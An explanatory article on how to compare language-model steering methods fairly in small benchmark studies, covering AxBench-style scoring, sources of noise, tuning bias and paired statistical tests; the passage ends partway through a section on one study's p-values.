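# Comparing Steering Methods Fairly in Small Benchmark Studies: Paired Comparisons, Win Counts and Ties

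## What is being compared when steering methods are benchmarked?

A steering method is any technique for making a language model show or avoid a chosen behaviour, such as writing formally, flattering the user, or bringing up a given topic. Researchers who propose a new method usually support it with a table that has a row for each method and a column for each task and model. Each entry is an average score from a few runs. If the new method has the highest average or wins most of the columns, they present it as better. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about language models and partly on how much a few noisy comparisons can establish about untested cases, which is an older problem in statistics.

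### The families of method

The simplest method is prompting. The user adds an instruction to the model's input, sometimes with a few examples of the desired behaviour, and does not change the model itself.

The other methods need access to the model's insides. A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for it, the token's activations. Activation steering changes those numbers while the model generates text. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, give the common form as

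h′ = h + αz

where h stands for the activations at one token, z for a fixed vector that points towards the behaviour, and α for the steering strength, the number that sets how hard the method pushes.

Methods of this form differ mainly in where z comes from. For a difference-of-means vector (DiffMean), the researcher collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, averages the activations over each group, and subtracts one average from the other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and the researcher steers with the feature whose label fits the behaviour. Learned interventions find the vector by training. ReFT-r1, for example, adjusts its vector until the steered model assigns high probability to sample answers that show the behaviour. Heyman and Vandeputte's method also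 learns how strongly to steer at each token, because they found that a prompt acts strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that its original training produced. LoRA, a version that uses fewer computing resources, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### AxBench and its scoring rule

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the first common test for these families. They took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features. A concept is a topic, style or trait that a method has to bring out in the model's text. Each method had to steer two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and the activation methods did so at two layers in each model. The researchers drew ten everyday instructions for each concept, using five to choose the steering strength and the other five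 for the final scores. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a steering prompt from the concept's description.

A judge, meaning a language model that grades the steered text, then gave each response three marks of 0, 1 or 2: one for the presence of the concept, one for relevance to the instruction and one for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks c, i and f:

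3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If a response gets 1 for concept and 2 for each of the others, the reciprocals add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the score is 3/2 = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. If the model ignores the concept and gets 0, 2 and 2, the ordinary average is still 1.33, but the harmonic formula would require dividing by zero. The rule therefore sets the score to 0 whenever any mark is 0, which is also the value the formula approaches as one mark shrinks toward 0. As a result, a fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept scores 0, as does gibberish that mentions it.

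Under this rule, a response can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Across the four combinations of model and layer, prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA 0.615, ReFT-r1 0.543, DiffMean 0.239 and SAEs 0.165. Since every nonzero score is at least 1, DiffMean's average means that at least three-quarters of its responses scored zero. The averages of the weaker methods therefore depend mostly on how often their responses score above zero, and much less on how high those scores are.

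*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Prompting no longer led on the AxBench-style overall score. It was beaten by A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts at every layer. The study also measured side effects, such as lost accuracy in mathematics and refusals of harmless requests. No activation steering method brought out the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage, so which method came out ahead depended on what the score included. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also uses AxBench's 500 concepts, comparing a new kind of adapter with LoRA on each concept.

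### Reading a results table

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a table of the more usual shape, with three models and nine tasks. The extract below covers two of the tasks and two of the methods. One task is to follow a general aim for the wording of an answer, such as more redundancy. The other is to include an exact marker of that aim, such as the characters "(i.e.,". The scores are again harmonic means, on a scale from 0 to 4.

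| Task | Model | Prompting | DiffMean | DiffMean minus prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | Gemma-2-9B | 2.72 | 2.98 | +0.26 |
| General aim | Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.54 | 2.76 | +0.22 |
| General aim | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.74 | 2.83 | +0.09 |
| Exact marker | Gemma-2-9B | 3.21 | 0.14 | −3.07 |
| Exact marker | Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.35 | 0.33 | −3.02 |
| Exact marker | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.10 | 0.39 | −1.71 |

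Each row is a cell, which is one combination of task and model in which every method gets a score. AxBench has only one task, and its four cells are the combinations of model and layer. A run is one complete execution of a method in a cell, with its own random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). Each cell here has 8 concepts with 30 test questions each, so one run yields 240 responses and one score. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini.

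A baseline is a method against which researchers compare a new one. Prompting is the baseline in the table, but the unsteered model is also a useful one. Unsteered Gemma already scored 1.38 on the general aim, so steering does not account for all of DiffMean's 2.98. The last column gives the paired difference, which is one method's score minus the other's on the same prompt, run or cell.

### Why a repeat would give different numbers

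AxBench contains an accidental measurement of noise. Prompting does not act on any particular layer, yet on Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.698 in the layer 10 column and 0.731 in the layer 20 column. The gap of 0.033 must come from some other difference between the columns, and there are several candidates.

Benchmark results depend partly on the choice of prompts. Any test uses only a sample of the questions it might have used, and running the same questions again doesn't show how much that choice mattered. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, three runs with different seeds gave standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average) below half a point out of 100. The scores are therefore reproducible on those questions, but the choice of questions is a larger source of uncertainty. The wording of prompts also matters. *GYROval* (2026) cites work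 by Mizrahi and colleagues in which 15 of 25 tasks had pairs of paraphrased prompts that tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

Sampling also adds noise, because a model usually picks each token partly at random and can produce many different texts from one prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), 12 models answered 10 prompts 100 times each. Differences among a model's answers to the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in how much the models produced, so the amount of noise depends heavily on what is measured. For methods that involve training, the seed can also affect the result of training.

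The judge is another source of variation, and possibly a bigger one. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), changing the seed moved scores only slightly, while adding a second judge reversed the order of two models in one of the settings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the judge model fixed and varied its instructions, which moved the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning moved it by up to 20.1 points. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in one benchmark's scores to differences in how generous the judges are, when each score rests on one generation and one judge. Such differences matter less when comparing methods, because a judge that is equally harsh to both leaves the gap between them unchanged, but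 a judge that prefers one method's style can still distort it. For AxBench's judge, Yang and colleagues cite a check in which its marks correlated with human marks at 0.58, against 0.57 between one human and another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge therefore matched people about as well as they matched each other, though people evidently disagree a good deal about these marks, and the check involved only five raters with 30 responses each.

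Most steering methods also depend on the examples used to build them. Yang and colleagues rebuilt each method from five different sets of 24 examples per concept. On Gemma-2-2B, DiffMean raised the overall score by an average of 0.027 over the unsteered model, but its gain on a given concept varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 0.039. Averaging over their 50 concepts smooths out much of this variation, but a study with a handful of concepts and one set of examples might well get the sign wrong. A control vector made from randomly shuffled labels, which should have no effect, changed the score by −0.017, so DiffMean's gain is not far above background noise. A-PSR's gain of 0.628 was much larger than its spread of 0.119. Prompting uses no training examples, so when a method is compared with prompting, only that method's score has this kind of noise.

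Benchmark results depend on how the steering signal is built from the examples, as well as on the examples. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) held the intervention fixed and changed only which activations went into the signal, and success rates changed substantially across three models and four task families.

The last factor is the choice of tasks and models. The effect of the task is starkest in the table above, where DiffMean leads slightly on a general aim but does very badly on an exact marker. The model can matter nearly as much. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 was only 0.065 behind prompting at layer 10 of the smaller Gemma model, but 0.671 behind at layer 31 of the larger one.

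### What a lead in the table could mean

Statisticians typically use p-values and confidence intervals to express how far chance might account for a result. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two methods were equally good. With a p-value of 0.03, two equally good methods would produce such a result in about 3 of every 100 such studies. It does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the methods are equal. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value.

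Both definitions rely on an imagined repetition, and a correct interval can still omit a source of variation that the reader cares about if that source doesn't change in the repetition. Yang and colleagues, for example, computed the confidence intervals for their strength curves by redrawing the concepts 5,000 times. They point out that these intervals therefore include variation from which concepts were drawn, but not from training seeds or from generating and judging the text again.

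What the reader cares about depends on the claim. The top three rows of the table, where DiffMean leads, might support any of these:

- DiffMean beat prompting in these runs.
- DiffMean would beat prompting again in these cells.
- DiffMean would beat prompting on new tasks and models.

DiffMean scored 2.98 in these runs, and prompting scored 2.72. Saying that DiffMean beat prompting in these runs requires no p-value, because sampling noise doesn't affect a claim about only the runs observed. The claim would be wrong only if the judge gave DiffMean higher scores for text that was not better steered.

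Whether DiffMean would win again in the same cells depends on sampling and seeds. It also depends on the training examples if researchers rebuild the vector, and on the prompts if they draw new questions of the same kind. Repeated runs can measure this variation if they vary these factors, and the lead of 0.09 on Llama looks the most vulnerable to it. Repeated runs can't reveal a judge's consistent preference for one method. That preference would affect every run, so repeating the study would make the result look more reliable without making it more correct.

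A claim about new tasks and models has to account for how much the paired difference varies from cell to cell. A hundred more runs in the top three cells would still cover only one task and three models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for the wider population need to be wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions were selected. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, reports pairs of language models that differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

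The same reasoning applies to tasks and models, but a small study has far fewer of these. DiffMean has a modest lead on all three models in the top three rows, so someone who had seen only those rows would have had good reason to expect another modest lead. On the next task, it lost by between 1.71 and 3.07 points on a four-point scale.

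## Was each method given the same chance?

A method that leads on every repeat may still owe its lead to how the researchers set up the comparison. They decide how many settings to try for each method, which baselines to compare it with, how much data to use for it and which kinds of damage to count against it. Any of these choices can put a method ahead, and extra runs with the same setup won't reveal it.

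### The best of fourteen strengths

Researchers usually try an activation steering method at several strengths and report the best result. A prompt has no strength setting, so it normally gets one try. This favours activation steering even when all the strengths are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck.

Suppose 14 strengths are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise. The highest of the 14 scores will be about 1.7 standard deviations too high on average. The score of a single prompt is as likely to be too high as too low, so its average error is zero.

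How much this matters depends on how many responses each score averages. Suppose a method's responses score 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, at every strength, so its true average is 0.25. If the researchers test each strength on five instructions and report the best strength's score, they will report 0.60 on average. An equally good prompt would average 0.25. Testing 500 concepts doesn't correct the error, because the reported score is too high for nearly every concept, so the overall average only gets closer to 0.60. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because some strengths are clearly bad and because all strengths are tested on the same instructions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

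### Choosing on some instructions and scoring on others

AxBench avoids this inflation because Wu and colleagues chose each concept's strength from 14 candidates on five instructions, then scored the chosen strength on the other five. The final result excludes the lucky scores, so the method in the example would average 0.25 again.

The split leaves five instructions for choosing the strength, which is too few to find the best one reliably. Suppose one of the 14 strengths has a true average of 0.50 and the other 13 have a true average of 0.25. With the same kind of noise, the researchers would pick the good one about a third of the time, and the held-out score would average about 0.33. That is a fair estimate of what the method achieves when tuned on five instructions, but it understates what the method can do at its best strength. Prompting's score isn't lowered in this way. Xu and colleagues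 also tuned on five questions per concept, and they say they don't claim to have found the best strength for every concept.

Held-out data can also show that a lead did not come from lucky tuning. *Where Steering Signals Come From* repeated its main comparisons over five random splits, using only validation questions to choose layers and strengths. Signals from the last token of the prompt still beat signals averaged over the answer, by 0.20 to 0.29 in success rate on the three models.

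For their SteerScope benchmark, Yang and colleagues chose the strength for each method that had the best average over their full set of concepts and prompts. They held out no data, and they acknowledge that this "may introduce some optimism". The bias should be tiny, because they chose one strength per method for all 500 concepts and each score they compared was an average over 5,000 responses. With the success rate from the example, the best of 14 such averages would be about 0.01 too high. Choosing a separate strength for each concept from its ten prompts would have inflated the score by almost 0.25.

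A single strength suits some concepts badly. When Xu and colleagues tuned the strength for each concept separately, the values they chose for DiffMean on Gemma ranged from 3 to 8 across eight concepts that were general aims for the wording of an answer.

### Stronger prompts and more data

The choice of baseline can change which method leads. In the table in the previous section, DiffMean beat prompting on the general aim on all three models, but that prompt contained no examples. Xu and colleagues also tested a prompt with three examples from the training data. DiffMean beat this prompt by 0.38 on Gemma, but lost to it by 0.06 on Qwen and by 0.37 on Llama. The three examples hardly gave prompting an unfair advantage, since DiffMean had 70 training pairs per concept.

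The wording of the prompt also matters. Yang and colleagues tested custom prompts, which another language model wrote for each concept, and a fixed one-sentence instruction with the concept's name filled in. In their English-language test on Gemma-2-2B, the custom prompts raised the overall score by 0.84 over the unsteered model, and the fixed instruction raised it by 0.60. A-PSR, the method that beat prompting in their study, scored 0.10 higher than the custom prompts, less than half the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

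A-PSR's lead also depends on how much training data it gets. The table shows gains in overall score over the unsteered model on two of SteerScope's tests.

| Model | Training examples per concept | Prompting | A-PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 144 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 144 | 1.03 | 1.18 |

A-PSR loses to prompting on both models with 24 training examples and wins on both with 144. The amount of data may not be the only cause, because the models sampled tokens differently in the two tests, and with 24 examples A-PSR used the strength that the researchers had chosen for 144. But prompting uses no training examples, and its gain changed by at most 0.06 between the tests, so the amount of data probably explains most of A-PSR's improvement.

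### Broad aims and exact markers

Whether activation steering can compete with prompting also depends on how specific the behaviour is. SteerEval, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, covers wording, personality and sentiment, each at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the broad aim might be to sound enthusiastic, the intermediate one to use celebratory emphasis, and the exact one to include the word "hooray". The table gives the benchmark's harmonic-mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over the three domains and three models. RePS is an activation method that learns its vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

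| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Prompting, no examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |

On broad aims, RePS matches the prompt without examples, and DiffMean is close behind. Both fall moderately behind on the manner of expression. On exact markers, RePS loses more than half its score and DiffMean almost all of it. Prompting would therefore nearly tie with both methods on a benchmark of broad aims but beat them by a wide margin on one of exact markers. Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why prompting did so well on AxBench, whose concepts are often very specific.

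Poor tuning could in principle explain DiffMean's collapse. For the exact markers in the wording domain, the search selected a strength of 1, the lowest value in the published lists, for 17 of the 24 combinations of concept and model. Presumably no strength produced the marker on the five validation questions, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. But a longer search might not have helped much, because in the examples that Xu and colleagues examined, the marker often failed to appear even at strengths that damaged the rest of the answer.

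### Effect against side effects

AxBench's overall score leaves out most side effects. Eleven of SteerScope's 15 metrics measure side effects, and one measures how strongly the concept comes through. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data.

Yang and colleagues also compare methods across a range of strengths. They plot the concept mark against average side effects at every strength they tried, so each adjustable method has a curve and prompting has a single point. An activation method would clearly beat prompting if any part of its curve showed a stronger effect with fewer side effects, but none did on either model.

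This comparison gives the activation methods far more chances to win than prompting. SteerScope includes 19 of them, for a total of 244 combinations of method and strength on each model, and any of these could have beaten the single prompting point by luck. This makes the negative result more convincing.

A method can win on the overall score without beating prompting on the curve, as A-PSR did. In the English test on Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept mark by 1.41 points out of 2, compared with 1.08 for prompting, but it lowered relevance by 0.20, compared with 0.04. The larger concept gain raised its overall score despite the loss of relevance. Across all eleven side effects, A-PSR lost an average of 12% of each metric's range on this model.

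That average gives each of the eleven metrics the same weight. Five measure general abilities, five measure safety and truthfulness, and one measures fluency. Fluency therefore counts for one-eleventh of the total only because the researchers measured it in one way and safety in several. Averaging also lets improvements on some metrics cancel damage on others. A model steered into gibberish might even look safer on one of the metrics, because it gives attackers no useful answers.

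Yang and colleagues tested whether the weights mattered by drawing a million random sets and checking, for each one, whether any other method, at any strength, both had a stronger effect and did less damage than prompting. No method did so in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one when every set of weights was equally likely. These figures dropped to 89% and 92% when most of the weight was on a few metrics.

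The check supports the claim that no activation method clearly beats prompting, but it does not show that prompting is the best choice. The method with the strongest effect is always unbeaten in this sense, however bad its side effects are. Someone who needs a stronger effect than prompting gives may reasonably accept A-PSR's side effects. The check also does not show whether the order of the activation methods depends on the weights. It probably does, because the methods ranked differently on different side effects, especially on the smaller model.

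### A method or one version of it?

AxBench reports in its subtitle that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs. Steering with an SAE requires a feature and a label for what the feature represents. AxBench took its labels, which language models had written, from the public catalogue Neuronpedia. Wu and colleagues themselves warned that the SAEs' low scores were partly due to the quality of these labels.

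Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each SAE feature's activity on the posts predicted each tag. After discarding rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They steered Gemma-2-9B towards those tags at two layers, testing 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They repeatedly chose a strength using three-quarters of the instructions and scored it on the rest, so their scores shouldn't suffer from the inflation described above.

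With tags from several forums, the SAEs scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model and SAEs less than 0.2. Tuning can't explain much of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose it separately for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench.

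The match with LoRA is much less secure, because they did not run LoRA on the new tags. They did rerun prompting, and its score rose too, which suggests that the tags were easier targets than AxBench's concepts. LoRA's score might also have risen. They reply that SAEs closed most of their gap to prompting on the concept score, which easier tags alone would not explain. This is a good argument that the SAEs improved, but it doesn't show how LoRA would have scored on the new tags.

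The SAEs had another advantage because their features determined which concepts were tested. Wu and colleagues had tried something closer to what a typical user needs. They started with a concept, used training data to find the feature that best detected it, and steered with that feature. Features chosen this way averaged 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 for features chosen by matching label. The two results are compatible if SAEs contain some features that steer well but often lack a good one for the concept a user has in mind.

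AxBench's conclusion therefore applies to particular SAEs, labels and concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is strong evidence against the broader claim that SAE features can't steer, since one successful version is enough to refute it, but it is weak evidence that SAEs in general match LoRA. They tuned their procedure on one layer and seven of the forums, and it also worked on the other layer and the remaining four forums. However, they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

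### Full tuning or fixed defaults?

A setting that suits one method can make another perform badly, which is the case for tuning every method fully. Steering strengths don't have common units. On Gemma-2-9B, the values that Yang and colleagues chose ran from 0.6 for one method to 290 for another. They also applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, because three of them had been built for that layer. In AxBench, DiffMean scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and only 0.178 at layer 20, so SteerScope probably understates its performance there. Tuning can also change a win count, as it did for Contrastive Covariance Steering (see "How many wins are enough?").

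Even a search for the best settings can be too narrow. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for safety-related behaviours, the best layer and strength showed little consistency across methods. The strengths chosen most often were the smallest and largest sizes tested, 1 and 3, so the best strength in those cases may well lie outside that range.

The case for fixed defaults is that tuning costs money and many users won't do it. In AxBench, choosing a strength took 14 × 5 = 70 judged responses per concept. Cheaper searches exist, but they work better for some methods than for others. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tests a shortcut that chooses the layer based on how clearly the activations for two groups of texts separate. The shortcut was most reliable for vectors averaged over many tokens. For vectors from the last token alone, the layer it ranked first gave a median of only 33% of the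 best layer's gain.

A comparison can still be unfair when each method gets the same number of settings. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) searched 40 strengths for one method, over a wider range than for the standard method, because the first method's gate can weaken the steering. That reason is sound, but the best score among 40 equally good settings will be about 2.2 standard deviations too high on average, by chance. This makes it even more important to score the chosen setting on held-out data.

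*LocUS* (2026) instead sets the same limit on damage for every method. The researchers chose each method's strength on validation data and rejected any strength that more than doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) or lowered its score on a knowledge test by more than 1%. They were less fair to one baseline, which steers a selected number of attention heads (components within a layer), because they set that number to match their own method instead of tuning it.

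Full tuning with held-out scoring is the stronger test of whether one method is better than another, as long as the baselines get the same treatment. Default scores are still worth reporting alongside it for readers who won't tune. AxBench's 70 responses would have been enough to compare 14 drafts of each prompt on the same five instructions, but neither AxBench nor SteerScope tuned prompting this way. This makes prompting's lead in AxBench more impressive and A-PSR's lead over prompting in SteerScope less so.

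## Why compare methods on the same prompts and runs?

Some prompts are easier to steer on than others, whatever the method. For example, celebratory language fits more easily into a birthday poem than into a conversion from miles to kilometres. If a researcher tests two methods on different prompts, one may score higher only because its prompts were easier. If the researcher uses the same prompts for both, they can subtract one method's score from the other's on each prompt, which removes the effect of difficulty common to both methods.

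### How much pairing saves

For two scores A and B, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. It equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. When the methods are tested on separate sets of prompts, the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances.

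Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, and the two methods' scores correlate at 0.8. Each variance is 20² = 400, and the covariance is 0.8 × 20 × 20 = 320.

- With separate prompts, the variance of the difference is 400 + 400 = 800, so the standard deviation is 28.3.
- With shared prompts, it is 800 − 640 = 160, so the standard deviation is 12.6.

Averaging over n prompts divides the variance by n. The variance is 160 with pairing and 800 without, so a paired comparison reaches the same precision with a fifth of the prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error (the standard deviation of the average) is 1.26 points with pairing and 2.83 without. A lead of 4 points is therefore more than three standard errors with pairing, but only 1.4 without, which chance could easily produce.

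The usual reference for this advice in language-model testing is Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set, and recommends reporting the average paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. In one example, Miller understates the benefit of pairing. For two models with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, he reports that pairing reduces the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half. Because of this error, he also gives 969 questions as the sample size for detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time, when it should be about 730.

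### When pairing gains little

When two methods' scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of their estimated difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. The reduction is 80% at a correlation of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.1. The correlation will be low if the methods succeed on different prompts, or if one of them fails almost every time, as DiffMean did on exact markers.

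Random variation in the generated text also lowers the correlation. Miller splits each score into the model's average over many possible answers to that question and a random remainder for the answer it gave. The remainders of two models are unrelated, so pairing removes only the variation that their averages share.

Suppose each method's scores have a variance of 400, half from differences between prompts and half from random variation between responses to the same prompt. Even if exactly the same prompts are hard for both methods, their scores correlate at only 0.5, and the difference between the scores has a variance of 400. Averaging five responses per prompt reduces the variance from responses from 200 to 40 for each method, and the variance of the difference falls to 80.

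In *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, Wang (2025) applied paired analysis to every pair of models on many tests and found that the noise from generating answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. If the same is true of steering studies, generating several responses per prompt will often be worthwhile.

### What two methods can share

Matching the judge is as important as matching the prompts. The same judge model should score both methods, with the same settings and identically worded instructions, because even a rewording that seems harmless can change the scores a lot.

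Two methods that learn from examples can also share those examples, so that a lucky set helps both.

Giving two methods the same random seed doesn't always match their runs. If the seed determines how questions are split into training and test sets, both methods get the same data. But if it determines which tokens the model picks, the runs soon stop matching. The model picks each token by combining a random number with the probabilities it has just computed, and steering changes those probabilities. Once the two texts differ, the same number can select "wonderful" in one and "the" in the other. If the program sets the seed only once per run, a longer response also uses more random numbers, so the next prompt may start at a different point in the random sequence.

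A shared seed does no harm in that case, but matching one method's run 1 with the other's run 1 helps very little. With few runs, it even makes a difference slightly harder to detect. With five runs per method, a lead must be 2.78 standard errors to reach p = 0.05 in a paired t-test, compared with 2.31 in an unpaired one.

### Three paired tests

The table shows invented scores for two methods on six prompts.

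| Prompt | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 66 | +6 |
| 2 | 45 | 43 | +2 |
| 3 | 88 | 80 | +8 |
| 4 | 60 | 61 | −1 |
| 5 | 31 | 24 | +7 |
| 6 | 79 | 71 | +8 |

The paired t-test uses only the last column:

1. Average the differences, which gives 5.
2. Compute their standard deviation, 3.69, and divide it by √6 to get a standard error of 1.51.
3. Divide 5 by 1.51 to get t = 3.32.
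4. Look up how often six differences would give a t at least this far from zero if the methods were equally good. The p-value is 0.02.

The 95% confidence interval for the paired difference runs from 1.1 to 8.9. An unpaired test on the same twelve scores has a standard error of 12.1 and a p-value of about 0.69. Researchers who collect several responses per prompt should average them within each prompt before comparing methods, because responses to the same prompt are not independent observations.

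The t-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution. The paired bootstrap replaces this assumption with resampling:

1. Draw six differences at random from the six, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average them.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

Here the range is roughly 2.1 to 7.5. It is narrower than the t-test's interval, which is a fault because six differences are a poor guide to how much new ones might vary. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, similarly warn that error bars that rely on averages being normally distributed work for thousands of questions but are inadequate below a few hundred. Many steering studies are in that range, including Xu and colleagues' benchmark, which has 240 responses per cell.

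McNemar's test is for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a response contains an exact marker. Suppose method A succeeds on 70 of 100 prompts and method B on 60:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 55 | 15 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 25 |

The 80 prompts on which the methods agree give no information about which is better, so the test uses only the other 20. The statistic, as given in Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025), is

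(n₀₁ − n₁₀)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀)

where n₀₁ and n₁₀ are the numbers of prompts on which only one of the methods succeeds. Here it is (15 − 5)² / 20 = 5. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the methods are equally good, which gives p = 0.025. Twenty prompts is a small sample, and an exact calculation that treats them as fair coin tosses gives 0.041. Comparing 70% with 60% as if the prompts were different gives about 0.14.

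### What the p-value covers

The t-test and the bootstrap are calculated the same way whether the differences come from prompts, runs or cells, but they support a different claim in each case.

| One difference per | Variation included | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Choice of prompts, randomness in the responses | Training examples, training seed, task, model |
| Run | Whatever changes between runs | Whatever stays the same, often the prompts |
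| Cell | Choice of tasks and models, noise within cells | Judge, rules for tuning |

McNemar's test normally belongs in the top row. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, recommends it for learning methods that can run only once. For methods that can run ten times, he prefers a test that involves retraining them on different halves of the data, because it directly measures variation from the choice of training set.

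In steering studies, all the prompts for one concept usually share one vector, so a researcher who wants to make a claim about new concepts should average over each concept's prompts and use one difference per concept. Ignoring such groups can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the passages.

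### Pairing over 84 tasks

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pairing can help in practice, though it benchmarks agents rather than steering methods. The study tested 13 models on 84 game-development tasks in Roblox's editor, with 16 attempts per task. For each pair of models, it took the difference in success rate on every task and ran a paired bootstrap over the tasks.

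For the median pair of models, the smallest difference that a paired comparison could detect 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, was 9.2 percentage points. Without pairing it was 18.3 points, so an unpaired comparison would have needed about four times as many tasks to detect the same difference. This ratio implies that two models' success rates typically correlated at about 0.75.

The 95% intervals around the models' averages all overlapped, so a reader who checked only those would have concluded that the benchmark couldn't separate any two models. The paired bootstrap separated 34 of the 78 pairs, though only 15 after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, agreed with the bootstrap on 75 of the 78 pairs, so the choice of paired test mattered much less than the pairing. Even with pairing, 84 tasks would often be too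 few to detect a 5-point lead.

### Fifteen trials of Painless Activation Steering

In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) paired whole trials. Their method automatically builds difference-of-means vectors from questions the model answered correctly or incorrectly. They tested three variants on 18 multiple-choice tasks and three models, with 15 random trials per task, and used a one-sided paired t-test to compare the steered model with the unsteered one.

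The unsteered accuracy varied with the seed, even though the models always output their most probable token. The seed therefore seems to have changed which questions went into the training, validation and test sets, and the steered and unsteered models then answered the same test questions.

The best variant for each group of tasks raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points on bias, 5.2 on morality and 34.8 on alignment (truthfulness and sycophancy). On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, only one of the models improved consistently. The vectors for the alignment tasks also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, by an average of 21 points for sycophancy and 13 for truthfulness. The t-tests only show that steering beat no steering, and a prompt with ten worked examples often did better than the vectors alone.

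The sycophancy figures seem inconsistent. One model has an unsteered accuracy of 0.54 and a gain of 0.51, which would put its steered accuracy above the maximum of 1, and the other two models have the same problem. Perhaps the accuracies and gains come from different sets of trials.

The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. Trials that repeatedly split one dataset reuse many of the same questions, so they are not independent. Dietterich found that a paired t-test over repeated random splits too often detects differences that don't exist, and advised against ever using it. Nadeau and Bengio later proposed variance estimates that account for the choice of training set. The version now in common use would replace the t-test's factor of 1/15 with 1/15 + 1/3, where 1/3 is the ratio of test questions to training questions in Cui and Chen's splits. This would make the intervals about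 2.4 times as wide. They would still easily exclude zero for gains of ten points, but not for many of the gains of one or two points.

### Tiny p-values from one set of neurons

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) rescale the activations of selected neurons to steer models that handle images and text. On one model, they compare their method with three baselines on each of four tasks, using a paired bootstrap with 1,000 resamples of 500 test items. They report p < 0.001 for all twelve comparisons.

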